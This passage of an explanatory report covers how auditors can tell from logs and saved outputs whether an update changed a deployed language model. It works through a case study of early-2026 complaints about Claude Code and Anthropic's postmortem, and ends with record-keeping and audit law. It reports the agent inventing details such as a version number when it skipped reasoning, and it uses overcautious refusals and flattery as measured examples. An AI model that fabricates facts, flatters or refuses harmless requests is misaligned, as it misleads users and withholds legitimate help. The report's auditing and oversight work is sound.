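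Often a company updates every stream at once, which leaves no unchanged stream to compare against. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) has a similar problem, because it compares two groups of researchers who could both use ChatGPT. It claims only that the groups changed by different amounts after the release, and does not treat the difference as ChatGPT's effect. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, suggests comparing people who use the same version for different tasks. If an update improves coding more than creative writing, people who mostly write code get a larger improvement. Tribbia validated the method on synthetic data. The method needs a measure of each version's quality on each task, which an auditor who can't query either version would have to find in old test reports.

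### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the update should not affect but a rival cause would. If the control changes at the same time as the outcome of interest, the auditor should suspect the rival cause.

For the customer-service system, one control is the share of new customers whose first message contains a factual mistake. These customers have not yet seen a reply from the model, so they can't have adapted to it. If the share jumps in the week of the update, either the customers or the logging changed.

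Zhang and Esposito used support tickets in a similar way. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Job candidates file both kinds through the same system, so a change in traffic or in how staff sort tickets should affect both. They claim only that the fall agrees in direction with the reviewers' scores, because the candidates' backgrounds were also changing and some groups may be more willing than others to complain about an interview.

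A stable control is evidence only against explanations that would have changed it. For example, customers' first messages would look the same even if the company had broken the order-lookup tool as well. The control must also have enough data, because with 100 first messages from each period, an auditor would usually miss a 5-point change.

### Describing how the replies differ

All these designs require the auditor to choose an outcome. An auditor who doesn't know what to measure can have a language model read both sets of replies and describe the differences. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do this for pairs of models that can still answer prompts:

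1. Send both models the same prompts, grouped by subject.
2. For each group, have a language model propose a difference between the two sets of replies.
3. Show another language model fresh replies without saying which model wrote them, and have it score how well each one fits the proposed difference.
4. Keep the differences that pass a statistical test, with a correction for the number tested.

The researchers tried this method on copies of a model that they had told to adopt one of 36 personas, and the method identified the persona in every run.

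*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used similar methods to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It found that the preview version used tables in 13.9% of replies, against 0.7% for the stable version. But the methods did not detect that another model had learned to assume its users were female, because few of the prompts were likely to bring this out.

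Both studies gave the two models identical prompts, but the prompts in old and new logs differ. To avoid mistaking new questions for new behaviour, the auditor can compare replies only within groups of similar requests, which relies on the same assumption as standardisation. The auditor can also split the old logs into an earlier and a later half and run the tool on those. Any differences it reports there can't come from the update, so they show how many false leads to expect.

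*What's the Difference?* (2025) uses a simpler method, which makes each finding easier to check. It looks for groups of words, such as "he" and "him", that appear more often in one set of outputs than in the other. The auditor can then read the replies that contain those words.

### The strongest claim from each design

The next table applies each design to the invented customer-service logs. Each claim also depends on consistent scoring and logging.

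| Design | Strongest sentence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | "The system resolved 82% of logged requests before the update and 70% after it." | Nothing further, because the sentence describes only the logs |
| Standardisation | "With last year's mix of requests, success rose by 2 points." | Requests of each type were equally difficult in both periods |
| Interrupted time series | "Flattery jumped 4 points above its earlier trend when the company released the update." | The earlier trend would have continued; to blame the update, nothing else changed that week |
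| Difference-in-differences | "The update lowered success by 6 points." | Customer service would otherwise have changed as sales did |
| Negative control, added to another design | "New customers' first messages did not detectably change, so a change in customers is a less likely cause." | A change in customers would have shown up in those messages |
| Description of replies | "For similar requests, the new replies apologise more often, including in logs set aside for testing." | Requests within each group are comparable |

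If the assumptions for a design are doubtful, the auditor can report bounds. Suppose the auditor thinks that, without the update, the change in customer service could have differed from the change in sales by up to 3 points in either direction. Under that assumption, the update lowered success by 3 to 9 points.

Bounds also help when a type of request is new. Suppose billing disputes make up 20% of present use but don't appear in the old logs, and the new system resolves 60% of them. The success rate on all other requests fell by 5 points. The old system might have resolved none of the disputes or all of them, so the overall change for the present mix of requests is between −12 and +8 points. The auditor can definitely report the 5-point fall on the other requests but can't tell whether the system as a whole got worse.

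Missing conversations can make the range even wider. Suppose the company kept 60% of its old conversations and 90% of its new ones, and flattery appears in 10% of the kept old conversations and 20% of the kept new ones. Comparing only the kept logs gives a rise of 10 points. But the missing conversations could contain any amount of flattery, so the old rate was between 6% and 46%, and the new one is between 18% and 28%. The change is between −28 and +22 points.

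The range narrows if the auditor assumes that the missing conversations in each period contain flattery no more than twice as often as the kept ones. The old rate was then at most 14%, the new rate is at most 22%, and the rise is between 4 and 16 points. Without that assumption, and even if none of the missing new conversations contain flattery, the rate still rose unless at least 30% of the missing old ones did, three times the rate in the old ones the company kept. Staff who know why the company deleted the old conversations may be able to judge whether a rate that high is plausible.

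## A log-based audit with a known outcome: Claude Code in early 2026

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the title of her post, issue 42796, as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". She supported her complaint with an analysis of old and new logs. Three weeks later Anthropic published its own account of what had gone wrong, so we can compare that account with what Laurenzo inferred from the logs.

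The logs came from Ben Vanik, who posted an analysis of them in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). They run from January 30 to April 1 and contain 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 reasoning blocks (passages a model writes to work through a problem before it acts). Claude Opus 4.6, the model Vanik was complaining about, wrote the analysis from his data. Some readers distrusted it for that reason, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the case. But counting tool calls takes little judgement, so the counts are more trustworthy than the analysis's explanations.

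### Did the agent's behaviour change?

The agent read 6.6 files for every file it edited between January 30 and February 12, and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. TechRadar quotes Laurenzo as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

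Chance is unlikely to explain so many measures moving the same way. But Vanik had also changed how he used the agent, and the "before" figures come from two weeks of much lighter use. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE, a compiler project. By early March he was running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. The 72 unread edits in the first period were 6.2% of the total, so there were about 1,160 edits, or 80 a day. The same calculation for March 8 to 23 gives about 930 a day.

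The reads-per-edit ratio varies with the kind of work. Reads fell from 46.5% to 31.0% of all tool calls, while edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. If edits had kept their old share, the ratio would have fallen only to 4.4. A user who moved from investigating code to writing it would cause a similar shift even if the agent had not changed.

Also, 26% of requests in March came from subagents, which the main agent launches for research and other side tasks. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, a count of the main agent's actions would miss the read. Comparing only main-agent sessions on the same project and similar tasks would reduce both problems, but the analysis doesn't do this.

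Two of its most striking figures need particular caution. Vanik wrote a script that catches phrases such as "should I continue?" and makes the agent keep working. It was triggered 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and never before that. But he added each phrase after a specific incident, and according to the analysis, nobody needed the script during the good period. If he installed it in March, the earlier count is zero simply because the script was not yet running. He could find out whether the agent was already using these phrases in February by searching its saved replies from that month.

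The analysis also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to Anthropic's API, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The February count looks too low, because the edit figures imply about 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, or roughly eleven for every request in the whole month. The estimated rise in monthly cost from $345 to $42,121 depends on the same count.

The logs show that Vanik's sessions went differently in March, but they are weaker evidence that the agent would have handled the same tasks differently.

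### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Claude Code showed the text of every reasoning block until March 4, then began hiding it, and by March 12 hid all of it. Each block still carried a signature, a long string of characters that users can't read. In 7,146 blocks with both visible text and a signature, the length of the text and the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The analysis therefore estimated the length of hidden text as about 0.38 times the signature's length, so a signature of 1,560 characters gives an estimate of 589.

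The median estimated length of the reasoning was about 2,200 characters from January 30 to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 from March 1 to 5, and 600 after March 12. The whole decline therefore happened while users could still see the text, and Vanik could have measured it by counting characters. Vanik needed the proxy only to support the claim that reasoning stayed short after Claude Code hid it.

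That claim assumes the relationship between the two lengths did not change in March, which a high correlation in the earlier data can't guarantee. Suppose Anthropic switched to a more compact signature when it began hiding the text, so that each character of signature represented twice as much reasoning. The true median after March 12 would then be 1,200 characters instead of 600, and the correlation in the earlier pairs would still be 0.971.

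Vanik could have compared the signature lengths of hidden and visible blocks from March 7, when Claude Code hid about a quarter of the blocks, and March 8, when it hid more than half. The lengths should be similar if Claude Code chose which blocks to hide without regard to their length. Vanik could also have switched the visible text back on with a setting, collected new pairs, and checked whether 0.38 still fitted.

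The visible text may also never have been the model's full reasoning. McCanna, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports in *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the signature contains the encrypted reasoning and that the readable text is a summary. If so, the 0.971 is a correlation with the length of summaries. This may help the analysis, because the length of a signature that contains the full reasoning is a better guide to the reasoning's length than the text is, and shorter summaries alone would not have shortened the signature.

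### Anthropic's reply and its postmortem

Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning was a change to the interface and did not affect how much the model reasoned. For the decline by late February he offered two other changes:

- On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code adopted adaptive thinking by default. The model now decides how long to reason on each turn, where previously it had a fixed budget.
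- On March 3, Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. Higher effort means more reasoning, but slower and costlier replies.

A change in March can't explain a decline in February, so only adaptive thinking fits the date. Cherny soon examined five sessions from another user and found that all of them had requested high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. He said that the model had invented details, such as a version number, on turns where it did no reasoning, and had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results.

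Five sessions from a dissatisfied user can't show how often the model skips reasoning and still gets the answer right. Cherny's finding identifies a plausible fault but doesn't establish how much harm it did.

On April 23 Anthropic published a postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the complaints to three changes:

- **March 4 to April 7:** the lower default effort, which Cherny had dated a day earlier. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, with much less delay.
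- **March 26 to April 10:** a fault in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when the user returned, but it did so on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had made earlier choices.
- **April 16 to April 20:** a new line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. When Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

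Anthropic says its API and inference layer, the systems that run the model, were unaffected. It doesn't mention the weights, but Claude Code sends its requests through the same API. If Anthropic's statement is correct, the three faults were elsewhere in the served system, as in the Grok incidents.

The postmortem supports Laurenzo's claim that Claude Code got worse, at least from March. It's fairly convincing on this point because Anthropic had little reason to invent faults in its own product. Whether it explains Vanik's logs is another matter. The table sets his weekly figures beside the changes that Anthropic has dated:

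| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 (logs start January 30) | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Fault that clears old reasoning |
| March 30 (logs end April 1) | 1.6 | |

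The new line in the system prompt came two weeks after the logs end, so it can't explain anything in them. The fault in idle sessions could have affected only the last seven days. The lower default effort was in place for four weeks of the logs, but affected only sessions that used the default. Vanik, commenting as noxa in the Hacker News discussion started by bcherny, said that the reasoning had been short for a month with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking disabled. He did not say when he chose these settings. If he chose them before March, none of Anthropic's three changes explains much of the decline he saw.

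### The decline in February

The ratio halved from 6.3 to 3.2 before the first change in the postmortem, then halved again to 1.6 by the end of March. The median reasoning block had already shrunk by two-thirds. The postmortem does not mention this earlier decline.

Adaptive thinking is one possible cause. Anthropic introduced it the day after the 2,200-character baseline period ended, and Cherny named it as a change that would have affected reasoning length. Its timing fits the drop in file reads less well, because the ratio was still 5.2 in the week of the launch and fell to 2.8 only the following week. A delayed update on Vanik's machines could explain the gap, but nobody has shown that the update was delayed.

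The launch also brought a new model. Sessions before the launch must have run on an earlier model, so the comparison between early and late February probably involves two sets of weights. Anthropic's claim that its inference layer was unaffected doesn't rule this out, because moving customers to a new model is not a fault in that layer. Vanik's analysis does not separate sessions by model.

A new model might also divide its reasoning differently. *Thinking Depth Regression* explains that disabling adaptive thinking on Opus 4.6 also turns off interleaved thinking, in which a model reasons between tool calls as well as before them. If an older model wrote one block of 2,200 characters and the new one writes four blocks of 550, the median falls by 75% even though the total is the same. Vanik could check this by adding up the signature lengths after each of his prompts.

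The work may have changed too. The ratio fell 71%, from 21.8 to 6.3, between the first and second weeks of the logs, before any change that either side has named. Laurenzo reported a drop of about the same size, 70%, from 6.6 to 2.0. The first week contains only three days and probably few edits, so the earlier drop may be a fluke, but it shows how far the measure can move without an update.

All of these explanations remain possible, and the published evidence does not decide between them. The cause of the February decline is still unknown.

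Hiding the reasoning clearly did not start the decline, because both measures had fallen before March 5. According to the analysis, the hiding nevertheless "correlates precisely" with a drop in quality, with March 8 as the dividing line. Users reported the drop that day, which was also the first day Claude Code hid most of the reasoning. The dividing line therefore came from the complaints, although an independent date was available for the lower default. An Anthropic spokesperson said the changelog had listed the lower default, according to Fortune (2026).

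Vanik also claimed that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, a claim the data do little to support. His evidence is that the longest median signature for any hour of the day was 2.6 times the shortest before March 8 and 8.8 times the shortest afterward. But the longest median after March 8 comes from 1 a.m., when he had only 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which has 50 blocks, the ratio is 2.6 again.

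Anthropic said it lowered the default to reduce delays and token use, and Cherny also mentioned cost in his reply. Laurenzo's side could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had traded some quality for cheaper responses, since Anthropic says much the same. Logs can't show whether Anthropic hid the reasoning to conceal this tradeoff.

### What Vanik could have rerun

Vanik had more than logs to work with, because Opus 4.6 was still available when Laurenzo filed the issue and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Code's releases by date and version number. If Vanik could still install a February release, he could have restored a project to its February state and run the same tasks several times on both the old and new releases. If the old release read many more files per edit, the cause would probably be the software on his machine or the settings it sends.

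Anthropic can turn some features on and off remotely, so an old release may not behave as it did in February. Vanik had already used a proxy to inspect the replies he received. If he had also recorded the outgoing requests, he could have checked whether both releases sent the same effort setting and system prompt.

Running the tasks with adaptive thinking on and off would test Cherny's explanation. Running them on the model Vanik used before Opus 4.6, if it was still available, would test whether the launch had changed the behaviour. If the older model read six files per edit and Opus 4.6 read two under the same Claude Code release and settings, the change of model could explain the February decline without a hidden fault.

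He could also have sent the tasks directly to the API with a simple agent of his own. Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so a decline there would contradict its account. In the Hacker News discussion, one user reported a decline in Claude models through another coding tool, and another noticed the same habits through GitHub's Copilot. These reports are a reason to run the test, but they are anecdotes without controls, and the first user didn't say whether he was paying for the API or using a subscription.

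In April, an auditor could therefore have started with retrospective log analysis and then rerun tasks. Rerunning even 20 tasks would have removed the largest weakness in Vanik's comparison, which was that his own work had changed.

### What only Anthropic could check

Rerunning Vanik's requests could not show which weights and server software handled them in February, but Anthropic would know this from its deployment records. Anthropic can also compare sessions across many users, while Vanik had only his own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, covering the whole disputed period.

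With such data, Anthropic could compare users on the default effort in early March with users who had already chosen a setting. Only the first group should change on March 4, so the second would serve as a comparison stream. Anthropic could also compare reads per edit before and after the Opus 4.6 launch for users whose projects stayed the same. The postmortem contains neither comparison.

Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because customers may forgive a bad default more readily than a weakened model. Its explanation also changed during the investigation. *Thinking Depth Regression* quotes Cherny saying around April 12 that Anthropic had ruled out faults in Claude Code's surrounding software as the reason users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. In its postmortem, Anthropic says the fault in idle sessions probably did cause such reports. This may be an honest correction,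 but it is a reason not to treat the company's early findings as final.

Anthropic had admitted more serious faults in 2025, when its *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed degraded replies in August and early September to three infrastructure bugs. Because the company has blamed its own servers before, its 2026 denial is somewhat more believable. The earlier case also shows that infrastructure faults can cause complaints much like those from 2026, so an auditor can't locate the fault from the complaints alone.

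There appears to be no public independent check of Anthropic's account, and outside commentators have mostly relied on it. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the models "were not to blame", but he was summarising the postmortem, not reporting his own test. InfoQ (2026) notes a complaint, which the postmortem does not answer, that Claude Code hands tasks to subagents running on the cheaper Haiku model.

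Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's account. The default effort, the instruction to clear old reasoning and the system prompt are all part of the requests that Claude Code sends, so old releases should contain traces of the three changes. These traces would confirm that Anthropic made the changes, but outsiders would need access to its deployment records to confirm that nothing else changed.

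## Wording findings to fit the evidence, and keeping records for later audits

The analysis of Vanik's logs was most reliable when it counted tool calls and least reliable when it explained them. An auditor can avoid this problem by working out what kind of claim the evidence supports before writing the finding. The auditing tool Vauban offers a table for this, which pairs five kinds of access with the claim each one supports:

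| What the auditor has | Type of report | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One model or endpoint at one time | Behavioural profile | The model behaved this way on these prompts |
| Two sets of outputs or test reports | Behavioural diff | Behaviour differed between the two versions |
| An endpoint that returns log-probabilities | Distributional diff | Token probabilities shifted in these cases |
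| Weights and activations on the auditor's own machine | Activation diagnostics | Internal signals correlate with behaviour |
| The original and the changed model | Model-change audit | The modification changed behaviour and internals in this way |

Vauban's software enforces a version of this table. The auditor declares a level of access, and Vauban works out the strongest claim that level allows, unless the auditor sets the strength by hand. Claims too strong for the declared access fail validation, and each report has separate sections for what the auditor can and can't claim.

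This is one tool's proposal, not an accepted standard. The check helps prevent careless wording, but it depends only on what the auditor had access to, not on the quality of the evidence. In a sample report, Vauban gives its highest rating to the claim that a later checkpoint refuses too many ambiguous but harmless requests. The rating follows the rule because the auditor had both checkpoints. But the report also lists as a limitation that the auditor used few prompts and should repeat the test with different wordings, so a claim can get the top rating even though chance could explain the result.

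### Problems with a single ranking

For claims about change, a row in the table doesn't necessarily support more than the one above it. Suppose one auditor has the changed model's weights and finds a pattern of activations that appears whenever the model refuses a request. Another has no weights, only the old and new systems' replies to the same 400 requests. The first auditor knows more about how the current model refuses, but only the second can show that refusals have risen.

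Vauban's documentation partly hides this problem by wording some claims as if the auditor had measurements from both versions. It suggests that an auditor with activations can report that an internal signal "shifted alongside the behavior", but that requires activations from both before and after the change. Likewise, an endpoint that returns log-probabilities gives only the current ones, so the auditor can't say they shifted without saved ones from the original. The software's own list has six levels instead of five because it separates weights from activations. Its "weights" level covers both a single model's weights and the difference between two models' weights, although only the difference is evidence of change.

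The table also understates what an auditor can learn from one model. An auditor with access to the model's activations can alter them and see whether the behaviour changes. In an experiment in Vauban's sample report, steering the model away from a refusal pattern reduced refusals on a small family of prompts. This is evidence of what causes the current model to refuse, not just of a correlation, but it doesn't show what made the model refuse more often than the original.

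The claim in the bottom row, that the modification changed the model's behaviour, holds only if a single modification separates the two models. If the company trained the model on service transcripts and then on customers' ratings, comparing the first and last versions measures the combined effect of both steps. How much of the change is attributed to each step can depend on the order in which the auditor counts them. The auditor also has to run both models with the same system prompt, settings and software, because differences in these may otherwise account for the change in behaviour.

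The table leaves out some common situations. It has no row for stand-ins, and it treats two sets of outputs as one kind of evidence whether or not their prompts match. Vauban's comparison software matches replies by prompt, which works for replay but not for ordinary customer logs, where the old and new requests differ. An auditor who used the second row's wording for such logs might report a change in customers as a change in the model.

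It would be clearer to drop the single ranking and state the evidence for level, change and cause separately. For each finding, the auditor would answer:

- **Level:** How does the model behave now, on which prompts, and how uncertain is the measurement?
- **Change:** What measurement of the original is there, and was it made under the same conditions?
- **Cause:** What differed between the two versions, and which other explanations has the auditor ruled out?

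If there is no evidence for one of these, the auditor writes "none". A single rating would hide differences in the strength of the evidence. For example, an auditor with the changed model's weights and a folder of the original's replies might have excellent evidence of the level, good evidence of the change and none of its cause.

### The same refusal rate with different evidence

Suppose the customer-service model refuses 72 of 400 ordinary requests (18%). The auditor uses the company's sales model as the stand-in, and it refuses 32 of the same requests (8%). The next table gives wording that the auditor could defend with each kind of evidence.

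| Evidence | Defensible wording |
|---|---|
| Changed model only | "The model refused 18% of 400 ordinary requests (95% interval 14.5% to 22.1%). We do not know whether the original refused more or fewer." |
| Changed model and a stand-in | "The model refused 18% of the requests and the sales model refused 8%. If the original's rate was within 4 points of the sales model's, refusals rose by between 1 and 19 points." |
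| Saved outputs and the live model | "On the same 400 requests, refusals rose from 10% to 18%, a rise of 8 points (4.4 to 11.6). We have not established the cause." |
| Logs only | "Refusals rose from 10% of logged replies in June to 18% in September. With June's mix of requests, the rise was 5 points, assuming that requests of each type were otherwise similar in both months." |
| Both models | "With the same system prompt, settings and software, replacing the old weights with the new ones raises refusals on these requests by 8 points. The company trained the model in two stages between these versions, and we cannot separate their effects." |
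| Both models and the checkpoint between the stages | "Refusals rose from 10% to 16% after training on service transcripts, and to 18% after training on customers' ratings. The last 2 points could be chance." |

The range for the stand-in is wide because it includes two kinds of uncertainty. The measured difference is 10 points. The assumed limit on the mismatch adds 4 points in each direction, and sampling error adds nearly 5 more. An auditor who reported only "6 to 14 points" would be treating the measured rates as exact.

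The saved outputs and the two live models show the same 8-point rise, but they support different claims about its cause. The saved outputs came from the whole served system as it was then, so new software or an unrecorded setting could explain the rise. With both models, the auditor can hold those things constant and attribute the rise to the weights. The intermediate checkpoint lets the auditor divide the rise between the two stages in the order the company used, but not determine what would have happened without the first stage.

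All of these figures except the one from logs describe 400 test requests. If the auditor drew the requests at random from last month's traffic, the figures also apply to last month's customers, within the margin of error. If the auditor wrote the requests, the report should say so and make no claim about the rate for customers.

With only the changed model, a tempting overclaim would be:

> "The September update made the model overcautious, and it now refuses 18% of customers."

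The word "made" names a cause, and "now" implies that the rate used to be different. "Overcautious" implies that the refusals were wrong, which the auditor hasn't checked, and the 18% is a share of test requests, not of customers. Suppose a reviewer then reads the refusals and judges 51 of them unnecessary. The auditor could write:

> "In September the model refused 72 of 400 ordinary requests, and a reviewer judged 51 of these refusals unnecessary. We have no comparable figure for an earlier version."

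Adding "may" to the first version would not fix it. "The update may have made the model overcautious" is true of almost any update, but many readers will take it as a finding. A range for the change is more informative, if the auditor can estimate one. If the range runs from a large fall to a large rise, the auditor should say that the direction is unknown.

### Records that would help a later auditor

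A company can save its next auditor much of this trouble by keeping records before each update. The most useful inexpensive record is the old system's replies to a fixed set of prompts, with several replies per prompt. If the company keeps the full text and not only the scores, a later auditor can score the replies for behaviours that nobody had considered when the company saved them. But the replies cover only the topics in the prompts, so if all 400 prompts concern refunds, the auditor can't use them to learn how the original handled medical questions.

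Log-probabilities are worth saving too. First-token log-probabilities from a few repeated requests are enough to detect very small changes, though not to tell whether a change matters. A company that runs its own model could also save the model's scores for every possible next token on a fixed set of ordinary texts. Diff Mining, which compares two models' logits, uses the original model only to get these scores, so an auditor should be able to apply it later using the saved scores instead.

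Diff Mining recommends using 30,000 positions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, a file of the original model's scores at those positions would take up about 7.7 GB, compared with 140 GB for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at the same precision. But the file is useful only for the texts it covers. To test whether the company trained on a disputed transcript, an auditor would need the original's scores for that transcript, and nobody can compute them once the original is gone.

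Saved replies are much less useful without the conditions that produced them. The company should keep each request exactly as its software sent it, including the system prompt, the temperature and any tool descriptions. Vauban records some of this automatically, including the generation settings, the list of scorers and its own version number.

Each record also needs the model's dated version name, the provider, the release number of the surrounding software and the time. With these, an auditor can sort logs by version, which Vanik's analysis did not do, and look for changelog entries around the date of a change. The time matters because a provider may change what it serves without changing the version name.

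#### Hashes and retained weights

A later auditor can use a cryptographic hash, a kind of file digest, to check that a file is the right one. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Vauban stores a SHA-256 hash of each set of saved observations it compares.

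Suppose the company gives an outside party the hash of its model's weights on release day. Two years later it hands an auditor a file that it says contains those weights. The auditor computes the file's hash, and if it matches the one the outside party holds, the file is the same. The outside party never needs to see the weights. But if only the company holds the hash, it could replace both the hash and the file.

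If the company has deleted the weights, the auditor can't use a hash to learn how the model behaved. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the company served that file to customers. And a mismatch doesn't show how different two files are, because saving the same weights with fewer digits changes the hash completely, even though the model may behave almost identically.

A later auditor can investigate new questions about the original model only if the company has kept its weights. With the weights, the auditor can send the original new prompts, examine its activations and subtract its weights from the changed model's. If the company has also kept the training data and recipe, the auditor can repeat the training with one step left out. The company should keep the system prompt and serving software with the weights and, if an audit might concern one stage of training, a checkpoint from before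 that stage.

Keeping the original model recoverable can take little storage if the fine-tune was made with an adapter. If the company merges the adapter into the weights but keeps the small adapter file, an auditor can subtract the adapter from the merged weights and recover the original, apart from rounding errors.

### What Anthropic has promised

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic publicly committed to preserving the weights of its released models. The commitment does not give outsiders access to those weights. It also doesn't mention old system prompts, settings or serving software, so it's unclear whether Anthropic could reproduce the system that customers used. Unless Anthropic publishes or deposits a hash of the weights in the meantime, outsiders will have no way to check years later that a preserved file is the model it released.

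Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model when the model is retired, and to keep the report with the weights. The company interviews the model about its development and use and records its answers, including any preferences about future models. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral views about its own retirement. These interviews are a poor substitute for a fixed set of test prompts. An auditor could not learn from an interview about retirement, for example, how often Sonnet 3.6 flattered people.

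Anthropic has kept only one retired model available, Claude Opus 3. Paying users of its chat service can use the model, and developers can request API access. Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests liberally, so an auditor can probably run new tests on it. Anthropic has not promised the same access to every future model.

### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to matter across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, and a provider that refuses access can be fined.

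The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated July 20, allows this access to include the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and may require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Most of the methods that need weights would be possible under these terms.

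However, only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power, so it isn't available to a customer's auditor. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's article on access requires a provider to keep earlier versions of a model, so the original may have been deleted by the time the Commission requests it. If the provider still has the original, the Commission could argue that it needs access to it to investigate the changed model, but neither article addresses this case.

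The Commission can also request the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up, and any further information needed to assess compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), a reprint of the law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers. An auditor may learn from these documents which training steps separate two versions, which is valuable for an attribution claim, but can't use them to get the original's answer to a new prompt.

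An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to keep the specific tests and results used to assess a frontier model for five years after its deployment ended, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. Where reasonably possible, the records had to be detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. A later auditor with access to them could have run the same tests on a newer model and compared the scores, even if the old model was gone.

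The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits that duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must keep for five years any information they redact from their published safety documents, but they don't have to keep the model or let an outside auditor examine it.

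Large developers must still publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one. An auditor could compare these summaries across versions if the developer used the same tests each time, but the law doesn't require developers to reuse tests. The assessments also cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, not flattery or unnecessary refusals.

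The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer follows the Act, including its own published safety framework. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for that purpose. The Act doesn't explicitly grant access to the current model. An auditor might argue that testing a safety measure requires it, but the argument is even weaker for a model that has been replaced. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid them to copy or keep materials, so a later auditor may not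 be able to check the earlier one's evidence.

Developers must keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy the model, plus five years. They must also publish a redacted copy, but DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The report has to describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. This could help a later auditor understand how the old model was tested, but the developer can delete the model without breaking the Act.

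Neither state's audit or safety-framework duties would normally apply to the company with the customer-service model, because it adapted someone else's assistant and its revenue is probably far below the threshold. If the company wants its next audit to cover change as well as current behaviour, it will have to arrange this itself. Its contract with the supplier could require notice before any change to the model and a period when both versions are available, and could let the company keep the old replies. While both versions are available, the company could run its fixed prompts on each under the same settings, which would take a few thousand requests.
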